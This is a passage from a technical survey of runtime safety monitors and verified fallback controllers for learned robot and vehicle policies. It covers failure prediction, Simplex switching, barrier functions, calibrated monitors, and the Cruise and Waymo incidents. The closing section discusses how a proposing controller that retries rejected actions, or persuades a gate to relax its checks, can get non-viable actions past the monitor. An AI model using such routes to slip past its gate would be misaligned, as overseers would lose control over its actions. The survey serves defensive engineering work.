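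Monitors also trade speed against false alarms. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a novelty score for the observations with an uncertainty score for the actions. When both scores had to exceed their thresholds, it still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold gave earlier warnings but many more false alarms. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a recovery system with which only 29 failures occurred without a trigger in 30,000 simulated episodes. The paper cautions that this does not establish how often the intervention was necessary.

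### Newer searches for the last useful moment

Three studies from 2026 come closer to Haider and colleagues' method by testing whether an intervention would still have worked. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed. They replayed failed runs with an emergency stop halfway through, then tried a later stop if the object stayed on the tray or an earlier one if it fell. They repeated this to narrow down the last moment when stopping would have kept the object on the tray. They used the method in simulation and on a real arm, where they had to physically reset the scene for each attempt.

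Shangguan and colleagues counted late alarms as errors. Ten versions of FAIL-Detect, using five novelty scores, flagged essentially every simulated run, and fewer than four in ten of their alarms were correct. These alarms came only 8% to 27% of the way to the last moment when an alarm would be useful, so lateness was not the problem. For Shangguan and colleagues' own failure predictor, at least 96% of alarms were correct in simulation and 90% on the real arm, and it caught about 98% or more of the failures. Unlike novelty detectors, it had the advantage of training on failed runs labelled with the last useful moment.

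On average, the predictor raised its alarm more than 90% of the way to the deadline. The researchers count this as a strength because the arm keeps working for longer, but it leaves little time for switching. If the deadline came 0.7 seconds into a movement, an alarm at 93% would leave about 0.05 seconds, less than two frames of their camera. In one real trial, they avoided an abrupt stop by slowing the arm as the predicted risk rose. The run, which would otherwise have dropped the object, finished in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

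Computing time matters more when a policy issues several commands at once. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitored a robot that commits to a fixed sequence of actions before looking again. If the sequence has 50 actions, the alarm comes after 30, and computing a correction takes as long as 10 actions, only the last 10 can still change. At a target of 5% false alarms per episode, the monitor raised timely alarms for 77.9% of failures when it compared observations with the expected effects of the robot's commands, and for 48.6% without the commands. This simulated result supports PEDM's approach of checking effects against commands, although the monitor also learned from examples of failure.

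Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of a simulated robot every 8 or 10 steps and restarted it repeatedly from each saved point. They define the deadline as the latest point from which some available response $a$ succeeds at least half the time:

$$H = \max\{t : \max_a Q(s_t, a) \ge 0.5\}$$

Here $Q(s_t,a)$ is the probability of completing the task in the remaining time. Of 66 failures of one policy, only 14 had a usable deadline if the robot carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding and backed away before trying again, raised this to 34. The other 32 had no usable deadline with either response. But for a weakened version of the policy, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures.

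One monitor, which raises an alarm when the gripper stops moving, raised it at step 133 on average, while the median deadline was step 44 among the 14 failures that were recoverable by carrying on. But the deadlines were so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so lateness alone does not show that a monitor is poor. When the researchers retested 20 failures with more restarts, the scripted recovery's chance of success did not simply decline over time in 8 of them, which supports the concern that earlier intervention is not always better.

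Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping and restarting after every alarm would save time. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would save time only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For the gripper monitor on the policy with 66 failures, the limit was 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. All the failures in this study were timeouts, so an early stop saved only time. An alarm that prevented an injury would justify many more false alarms. Using the scripted recovery instead of a restart reduced the time added by the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main policies no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

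## Switching to a fallback controller that can be proved safe

Haider and colleagues found the last moment when a fallback could still help by replaying each failed episode backwards from the drop. If engineers have a model of the machine and its fallback controller, they can calculate that moment in advance and transfer control just before it passes. They then need a safety proof only for the fallback, and the learned controller can remain a black box.

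### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which switches from an untrusted controller to a verified fallback when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) distinguishes Simplex from two closely related designs: shields, which reject or replace single actions, and safety filters, which modify them.

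*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) cites *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha and colleagues, 2001) for the original method. Much of the later work concerns aircraft, for which the standard ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance. Miller and colleagues also cite two applications by Cofer and colleagues: a 2020 paper on learned aircraft taxiing and a 2022 flight test of a neural network for collision avoidance.

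Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, designed a switch for a simulated drone with six rotors. The fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute, so the switch can act only once per flight. The researchers trained the switch by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted airspace and a smaller penalty for opening the parachute. Raising the parachute penalty makes the switch act less often, but the drone may then leave the airspace more often. To keep the switch easy to inspect, they limited it to a weighted sum of a few features, such as the wind and the direction to the nearest boundary. It outperformed a hand-designed switch in their simulations, but they did not prove it safe.

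### Recoverable sets and the switching rule

A proof starts with two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which the harm has not happened, for example every position and speed at which a vehicle is not touching an obstacle. The recoverable set $R$ is smaller. It contains only states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\pi_B$ be the fallback controller. Miller and colleagues require that every state in $R$ is safe and that the fallback never leaves $R$:

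$$F(s, \pi_B(s)) \in R \quad \text{for every } s \in R$$

The switching rule accepts the action of the learned controller $\pi_L$ only if the next state is still recoverable:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_L(s_t) & \text{if } F(s_t, \pi_L(s_t)) \in R \\ \pi_B(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short induction proves that this rule is sufficient. Suppose the system starts in $R$ and is still in $R$ at step $t$. If the switch accepts the learned action, the next state is in $R$ because the switch has just checked it. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is in $R$ by the definition of $R$. The system therefore never leaves $R$, which contains no unsafe states. The argument uses no property of $\pi_L$, so it would hold even if the learned controller issued random commands.

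Accepting every action that leads to a safe state does not guarantee safety, as Miller and colleagues show with a system of three states. The learned action leads from the first state to the second, which is safe, but from there both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. By the time the switch predicts harm, the fallback can no longer prevent it. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the chain of safe states that leads inevitably to an unsafe one can be longer than any fixed lookahead.

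The proof also covers only the harms that engineers have put into the unsafe set. Malaniya and colleagues built a switch with a different guarantee. Their fallback provably reaches a goal and stays there, and under the paper's assumptions the combined system does too. But the switch does not detect or prevent collisions or other violations on the way.

### Braking from 15 m/s

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards an obstacle. Its fallback controller needs 0.5 s to take effect, during which the vehicle holds its speed, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

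$$d_{\min}(v) = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

At 15 m/s this is 7.5 m during the delay plus 22.5 m of braking, so the vehicle must switch at least 30 m from the obstacle. A state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least $d_{\min}(v)$. (Once the fallback has taken over, the state must also record how much of the delay has passed.)

The switch checks the next state, so the decision depends on the command as well as the distance. The table assumes a new command every 0.1 s.

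| Distance now | Learned command | Distance and speed after 0.1 s | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | Hold speed | 30.50 m at 15.0 m/s | 30.00 m | Accept |
| 32 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 30.49 m at 15.2 m/s | 30.70 m | Switch to fallback |
| 31 m | Hold speed | 29.50 m at 15.0 m/s | 30.00 m | Switch to fallback |
| 31 m | Brake at 3 m/s² | 29.52 m at 14.7 m/s | 28.96 m | Accept |

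A monitor that only predicted collisions two seconds ahead would also switch at 30 m if the vehicle held its speed. At 25 m/s, the same monitor would switch at 50 m, but the vehicle needs 75 m to stop.

The example also shows why a correct switching rule can be too cautious. At 25 m from the obstacle, the fallback can no longer stop in time, but a learned controller might still steer around it. The rule never lets the vehicle get that close, because the fallback can only brake. Miller and colleagues give an abstract version in which the switching rule never uses the untrusted controller, even though always using it would be safe.

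### A property of the state, not its familiarity

This monitor uses no training data or measure of similarity. If the obstacle is a pallet of a kind the controller has encountered thousands of times, the monitor still switches at 30 m. If the obstacle has an unknown shape and colour but is 100 m away, the monitor does nothing, whereas a novelty detector would probably raise an alarm. The monitor therefore covers familiar but unsafe situations that a novelty detector misses, and does not switch for harmless novelties.

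To prove that switching to a fallback controller is safe, engineers have to define the harm in advance, measure how close the system is to it and know how well the fallback works. A novelty detector needs none of this, but it can't determine whether a vehicle could still stop. It can flag a state from which the vehicle could stop, or miss one from which it couldn't. The proof of safety applies only to the check for recoverability, which tests whether the fallback can still prevent the harm.

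### Computing the recoverable set in advance

A formula describes the recoverable set for a vehicle on a straight line, but for most machines engineers have to compute it. One way is to start with all the safe states, remove those from which the fallback's next step leads to an unsafe or already removed state, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest recoverable set for that fallback. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, does something similar for continuous motion and finds the states from which the best possible controller could stay safe.

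These methods need a model of the dynamics and a description of the unsafe states. If the model also includes bounds on disturbances such as wind, the guarantee can cover every disturbance within them. The check in service is then little more than a look-up, but the computation beforehand grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*). A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and $10^{20}$ for ten. A drone's position, velocity and orientation alone take ten variables.

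### Simulating the fallback at every step

In model predictive shielding, a monitor avoids the grid by checking only the state that the system is about to enter. It simulates one step of the learned controller and then a fixed number of steps of the fallback. The switch accepts the learned action if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small region where engineers have already proved that the fallback can keep the system. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the previous check established that it can reach that region.

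The check requires a simulator, a fallback controller and the small proven region, which is usually the neighbourhood of a resting point such as a level hover. It simulates one recovery per decision. If the simulator is exact and nothing is random, the guarantee is as strong as that of a precomputed set. A short simulation reduces computation but causes the check to reject states from which the fallback needs longer to recover.

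The proof of safety also depends on exact timing. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested model predictive shielding on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane. There were no violations in 97.8% of episodes, and they link the violations in the other episodes to sending commands at discrete intervals.

### Control barrier functions

A switch is either on or off, so a vehicle may go from full speed to full braking in one step. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual response. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside a recoverable set and zero on its boundary. The monitor allows a command only if $h$ does not fall too quickly:

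$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. Far inside the set, $h$ is large and almost any command is acceptable, but at the boundary $h$ is zero and must not decrease. If the learned controller's command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition.

For the braking vehicle, leaving out the delay, $h = d - v^2/10$ is the distance that would remain after full braking. Working out the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration $u$:

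$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 52.5 m from the obstacle. At 37.5 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 30 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 22.5 m it must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere inside the set, so the filter always permits at least one command.

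The filter takes little compute to run, but it needs a valid function $h$, which becomes harder to find with more state variables. Yun and colleagues avoid this search with backup control barrier functions, which define $h$ using the simulated path of the fallback controller. At each decision, the filter calculates how a small change in the current command would affect the safety margin at every point on that path, then picks the closest command that keeps all the margins acceptable. The compute needed for the most demanding part of this calculation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the compute needed for a grid.

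The fallback can itself be a neural network. Yun and colleagues trained one to steer the system quickly and safely into the small proven region, where a simple linear controller takes over. Only the linear controller needs a proof, because the filter simulates what the network would do from each state before relying on it. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned fallback could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Near the altitude limit, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%.

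The quadrotor had to stay at or below 3 m while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m. The researchers trained each method ten times and flew 1,000 episodes with each resulting controller. The table gives the typical distance from the reference path, which cannot be zero because part of the path is above the height limit.

| Method | Typical position error | Episodes without a violation |
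|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a small penalty for violations | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a large penalty for violations | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Plain barrier function | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Backup barrier function, hand-designed fallback | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Backup barrier function, learned fallback | 0.59 m | 100% |

The best method was also fast, taking 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. Its guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics, and the quadrotor was simulated. The 10,000 episodes without a violation are therefore good evidence that the method works as designed, but they don't show how it would perform on a real quadrotor whose motors or surroundings differ from the model.

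### Backup plans under a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli do not require a known model. Their monitor learns the dynamics from recorded transitions using Gaussian processes, which predict an average outcome and its uncertainty. The monitor simulates the fallback's plan with this learned model and calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the system's state at each step. It accepts the learned action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the small proven region.

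Engineers still have to supply the fallback and the proven region. They also choose $\epsilon_t$, the accepted probability at step $t$ that the fallback would fail to bring the system back. The probability of a violation over $T$ steps is then at most the sum

$$\epsilon = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t$$

If the tolerated risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of completing a 1,000-step episode safely is only about 90%. This bound is cautious because it adds up the risks of all the steps as if each led to a separate failure. It depends on a well-calibrated model and on outcomes that roughly follow a bell curve.

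In all ten of Goodall and Belardinelli's simulated tasks, the system had no violations at the end of training, although some occurred earlier while the model was still inaccurate. On Cart-Pole, with 1,000 recorded transitions, the check took 0.75 seconds for a 5-step recovery and 6.5 seconds for a 100-step one, both too slow for a controller that issues ten commands per second. Simulating random recoveries instead would be slower still, since a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 of them per check.

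Unlike the other monitors, this one responds to unfamiliar states, because the predicted regions become wider where the model has little data. But it switches to the fallback only if a region becomes so wide that it extends into unsafe states or no longer fits inside the proven region.

### How often the learned controller keeps control

The usual objection to these switches is that they intervene so often that little of the learned controller's performance remains. Miller and colleagues measured this in simulations where one vehicle or aircraft follows another without hitting it. The untrusted controllers were hand-written rather than learned. The researchers compared a switch trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional one, which calculated all the states that the untrusted controller might reach and handed control to the fallback if any of them was unacceptable.

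The trained switch earned 1 point for each step on which it used the untrusted controller, and received a penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty has to outweigh everything the switch could earn:

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of states. The researchers replaced $n$ with the maximum length of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, while the discounted reward of even an endless episode is at most 200. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible switch under these rewards is safe whenever a safe switch exists. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in charge, averaged over 100 random trials per task.

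| Task | Conventional switch | Trained switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from the car in front | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following another on a curved path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The objection is therefore justified for some conventional switches, but much of the caution is avoidable. Neither switch allowed a violation in these trials. For the trained switch, the evidence of safety comes mainly from testing, because the proof describes the best possible switch and training may not find it. With no violations in 100 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The conventional switch used a recoverable set only for the car. Elsewhere it used the safe set, because the recoverable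 set was too hard to compute.

Learned controllers can do much better if they train with the switch in place. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to balance pendulums and quadrotors while issuing as few commands as possible. Their monitor uses a simple formula to predict the tilt at the time of the next command. If the tilt would exceed a limit, a linear fallback takes over. The researchers set the limit below the angle at which the fallback would need more force than the motors can deliver. The controller lost 100 points for each override in training, so it learned to avoid them. On Cart-Pole, the best controller trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning, triggered the fallback in 0.04% of its decisions. Controllers trained with another algorithm, SAC, never triggered it in the tests.

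These tasks all involve staying near a known balance point, where a linear fallback works well. An override rate of 0% also means that the tests never exercised the fallback. This matters most for the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and is the largest system that Haroon and colleagues studied. The SAC controller flew it without any overrides, but the mathematical condition behind the fallback's guarantee did not hold for that system.

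A controller can also learn to depend on the filter. Yun and colleagues trained their quadrotor controller with the filter in place but without a penalty for corrections. When they removed the filter after training, every episode had a violation. When they added the filter to a controller trained without it, every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41% to 45% larger than with joint training. Developers who add a filter to a frozen controller should therefore expect to lose some performance.

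A weak fallback can prevent the learned controller from ever acting. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested their monitor on a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward. The fallback was a linear controller that could hold the robot upright only near one posture, so the region where it was proven safe was small. The robot never fell, but the monitor overrode the learned controller at every one of the 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overrides to the quality of the fallback and the size of the proven region, and note that finding large enough regions for such robots remains an open problem.

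## Why an alarm does not guarantee a safe fallback

A system can crash even if its novelty detector raises a correct alarm and its fallback controller takes over at once, because the alarm may come too late. Suppose the vehicle from the braking example is driving at 15 m/s towards an obstacle with an unfamiliar shape, and its fallback needs 30 m to stop it. At first the obstacle fills only a few pixels of the camera image, so the novelty score stays low until the vehicle is 25 m away. The vehicle travels another 7.5 m before the brakes take hold, then brakes over the remaining 17.5 m and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

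Novelty and recoverability are different quantities, so even an error-free detector can raise its first alarm after the vehicle has left the recoverable set. Some alarms in Haider and colleagues' robot-arm tests also came too late.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) demonstrates that an alarm does not guarantee a safe fallback, using a simulated drone whose monitor was perfect by design. The drone had to cross a busy road, using a vision sensor to estimate its position. When the sensor failed, the monitor detected the failure immediately and the drone had to land. One version of the controller started planning the landing only after the alarm, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

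### When the novelty breaks the fallback

Engineers compute the recoverable set from a model of the machine, and the unfamiliar event may be a change in something the model describes. On a slippery road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the vehicle needs

$$d_{\min} = 0.5 \times 15 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 45 \text{ m}$$

The switch is still set for a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², so it leaves the learned controller in control until the obstacle is 30 m away. The fallback then brakes as designed, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s. The safety proof is valid, but it assumes a deceleration that the vehicle cannot reach on this road.

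A detector such as PEDM compares the effects of commands with those in training. It could detect the poor grip, but only once the vehicle brakes harder than 3 m/s², because gentler braking works normally on both roads. If the fallback's emergency stop is the first hard braking of the journey, the alarm comes 15 m too late.

A fallback can also depend on the sensor that caused the alarm. Pulling over to the kerb usually requires a camera, although full braking in a straight line does not. The recoverability check requires the distance to the obstacle. If mud covers the lens, a novelty detector may correctly flag the image while the switch uses a distance estimate of 60 m for an obstacle that is 20 m away.

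### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show what can go wrong after a system recognises an unusual situation, though neither is specific to reinforcement learning.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car steered right and braked hard, but still hit her before it stopped. Its software included a subsystem that detected collisions and, depending on the kind of collision, made the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. The subsystem misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024)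 filed with California's utilities regulator. She was injured but survived.

The engineering consultancy Exponent found that three errors led the car to drive on, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian 6 metres*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

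The software detected the collision but chose the wrong response. Pulling over protects passengers and traffic after many collisions, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. To choose correctly, the software had to interpret the scene accurately just after the collision had made that difficult.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles, which at those rates gives only a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision, so road experience was unlikely to reveal the flaw beforehand. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this case.

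### When there is nowhere safe to stop

An aeroplane in flight can't stay still. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated vehicle with a similar limit, a minimum speed of 9 m/s. Its fallback is to slow to that speed, turn away from the nearest obstacle and circle. At the vehicle's maximum turning rate of 45 degrees per second, the circle has a radius of about 11.5 m. The fallback therefore works only where there is room for that circle, and a real aeroplane would also have to land eventually.

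Stopping can be a poor fallback even for a car, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the street. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of a junction, so other cars had to swerve around them.

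Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During a power cut one Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

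Asking staff for confirmation works well when one vehicle meets an unfamiliar situation, but during the power cut hundreds of vehicles met the same one and depended on the same staff. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the vehicles send 60, then after 15 minutes 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. An estimate of alarm rates that treats each journey as independent would miss this risk.

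Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets may have required moving particular vehicles first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, and that hundreds of immobile taxis could block the emergency services in an earthquake or fire.

Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the vehicles to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it also announced a software update to make the vehicles cross such junctions "more decisively". If the update makes requests for a human check rarer, it will reduce the congestion, but the vehicles will also make more of the difficult decisions without one.

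### The risk in every switch and every return

Each alarm exposes the system to the risks of the fallback. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. In the earlier calculation with 1 dangerous episode in 1,000, the detector raised 5,090 alarms per 100,000 episodes, and 95 of them were warranted. Suppose each warranted alarm prevents one accident, and each switch to the fallback has some probability of causing an equally severe one. The detector then reduces the number of accidents only if that probability is below 95/5,090, or about 1.9%. The fallback has to be safer if the learned controller is already safer. If only 1 episode in 100,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to about 0.019%.

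Returning control to the learned controller may not be safe either. A low novelty score means that the inputs look familiar again, but the fallback may have stopped the vehicle in the middle of a junction, where no training episode began. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by not returning control after a fault. Their drone stays on the ground, which is acceptable if faults are rare but not if false alarms are frequent.

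Cherenson and colleagues do allow a return, as soon as a new check shows that the system could still switch to the fallback in time. But their guarantee applies to each check separately, so the risks add up, as with Goodall and Belardinelli's monitor. With a 1% chance of error per check and 20 checks per second, the upper bound on the total chance of error reaches 100% after five seconds. Engineers can restore a guarantee for the whole journey by making the checks progressively stricter, but the fallback will then take over more often.

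### Slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early remedy. A neural network helps a robot navigate from camera images, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error serves as the novelty score. When the score is high, the robot stops relying on the network and reverts to a more cautious planner.

Slowing down helps even if nobody knows what has changed, because a slower vehicle can tolerate larger errors in its model. At 15 m/s, the slippery road lengthens the stopping distance from 30 m to 45 m. At 5 m/s, the stopping distance grows only from 5.0 m to 6.7 m. But the vehicle needs time and grip to slow down, so this remedy depends on an early alarm.

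Sinha and colleagues criticise this line of work because its fallbacks suit only one application or are simply assumed to be safe. They also object that Richter and Roy's method assumes the network works perfectly on familiar images. A design with a safety guarantee must allow for the network's ordinary errors as well as its failures.

### Keeping a recovery plan ready

Sinha and colleagues base their design on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again. Their Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans at every step, one to pursue the task and one to reach safety without the camera.

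A neural network computes an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the state $x_t$ from camera images. A second, simpler measurement $y_t = g(x_t)$, such as speed from wheel sensors, covers only part of the state but is always accurate. Engineers choose a set $E$ of errors that the controller can tolerate. A perception fault occurs when the error $x_t - \hat{x}_t$ falls outside $E$.

The engineers also identify a recovery set $X_R$, in which a simple recovery policy $\pi_R$ can keep the system safe using only $y_t$. For every state $x$ in $X_R$ and every disturbance $w$ within known bounds, the next state must remain in the set:

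$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in X_R$$

Here $f$ is the model of the dynamics. For the drone, the recovery set can be all landed positions away from the road, and the recovery policy leaves the motors off.

Let $S_k$ be the set of all states the system might be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given the tolerated errors and disturbances. The controller may only choose plans that satisfy three conditions:

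$$S_k \subseteq X \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, T, \qquad S_{T+1} \subseteq X_R, \qquad u_t = u_t^F$$

The first condition keeps the fallback plan within the safe set $X$, and the second makes it end in the recovery set. The third requires the task plan and the fallback plan to start with the same command, so the system can continue with either plan after it carries out that command.

If the estimate fails at the next step, the system continues with the fallback plan from the previous step, when the estimate was still good enough. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if a valid plan exists at the start and the monitor raises its alarm no later than the first fault.

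The condition changes how the system behaves before any alarm. As the simulated drone approached the road, it kept open the option of landing on the near side. It then slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan for reaching the far side without vision. In another test, the drone's vision failed during landing. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew the drone up into open space, while a controller that relied on vision always working crashed it.

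### Calibrating the monitor on faults

The guarantee requires a timely alarm, so Sinha and colleagues need a bound on misses, which calibration on familiar episodes can't give. They collect runs that include perception faults and record the novelty score at the first fault in each. They then set the alarm threshold near the lower end of these scores, so that the score at a new fault will probably exceed it. Dependence between consecutive readings does not matter because each run contributes only one score, as in calibration on whole episodes.

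With $m$ recorded faults, the probability that the monitor misses the first fault is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + D$$

The engineers choose $\delta$. The last term, $D$, measures how much the faults in service differ from those in calibration. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $D$ is 0, a bound of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 10,000 faults. The bound holds for any novelty score, but a poor score will cause many false alarms.

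Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In the tests, rain, snow or other conditions could reduce visibility partway through a run. The controller tolerated errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 m in distance, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a halt.

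They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting. Even with bounds as low as 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft in a run without a perception fault. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. A novelty score from an ordinary autoencoder can therefore support a strong guarantee when the rest of the system allows for its errors.

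The guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds and that the simpler measurement remains accurate. Calibration also requires the aircraft's true position, which is easy to get in a simulator but takes a second positioning system on a real runway. Most importantly, the weather in service has to come from the same distribution as the weather in calibration. If it doesn't, $D$ is above 0, and Sinha and colleagues say they cannot bound it tightly without further assumptions. With $D = 0.2$, a 10% bound on misses becomes 30%. The method therefore covers unfamiliar situations much better when they are of a kind already known at calibration.

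### When the safety argument can leave out the learned controller

A guarantee calibrated on complete runs applies only to the controller that produced those runs. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when a safety argument can rest on the monitor and fallback alone, so that developers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the argument. Their answer is purely theoretical. They call the source of proposed actions the generator and the component that accepts or rejects them the gate.

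An action is viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to recover. The argument needs three conditions:

- Before each decision, the gate produces a set of permitted actions. With high probability, the whole set contains no action that isn't viable.
- The generator can't reach the motors except through the gate, and can't persuade the gate to relax its checks.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the system stays safe as long as it carries out only viable actions or uses the fallback after a history without gate errors. This proof may have a small failure probability $\eta$.

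The first condition concerns the whole set because many tests check only one action at a time. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts a non-viable action 5% of the time. If a generator proposes ten non-viable actions in turn, and the errors are independent, the gate accepts at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If each test has an independent 5% chance of error, the probability of at least one error across 50 proposals is 0.92. Retrying after each rejection is enough to create this risk, even if the generator is not adversarial. If the errors always occur together, retrying adds no risk. If engineers don't know how the errors depend on each other, they would have to test each of ten actions at a 0.5% error rate to keep the total probability of error at or below 5%.

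A learned controller that issues one command per step does not retry in this way, but newer robot policies often propose several actions. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) draw several short action sequences from a frozen policy, check each one, and carry out the most promising one that passes. Their check also covers a few more steps in which the robot brakes or holds still. Even so, an action that passes can lead to a place where the policy no longer proposes anything acceptable. In a simulation where a unicycle had to avoid a forbidden zone, the success rate rose from 0.81 to 0.99 when they also estimated whether acceptable actions would remain available.

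Under their three conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a safety violation over $T$ steps is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

The gate works with a set of states that the system might be in. $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside this set, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that, at step $t$, the gate permits an action that is not viable for at least one state in the set. A gate that uses a fixed, exact calculation has $\varepsilon_t = 0$.

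### Two roads that look the same

The bound is useful only if the gate can narrow down the possible states, and Wan and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose the vehicle is 40 m from the obstacle and the learned controller wants to hold its speed of 15 m/s. This is viable on a dry road, where the fallback needs 30 m, but not on a slippery one, where it needs 45 m. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the gate refuses the command on the dry road, and $\alpha$ the probability that it permits a non-viable command on the slippery road. Then

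$$\alpha + \beta + D \ge 1$$

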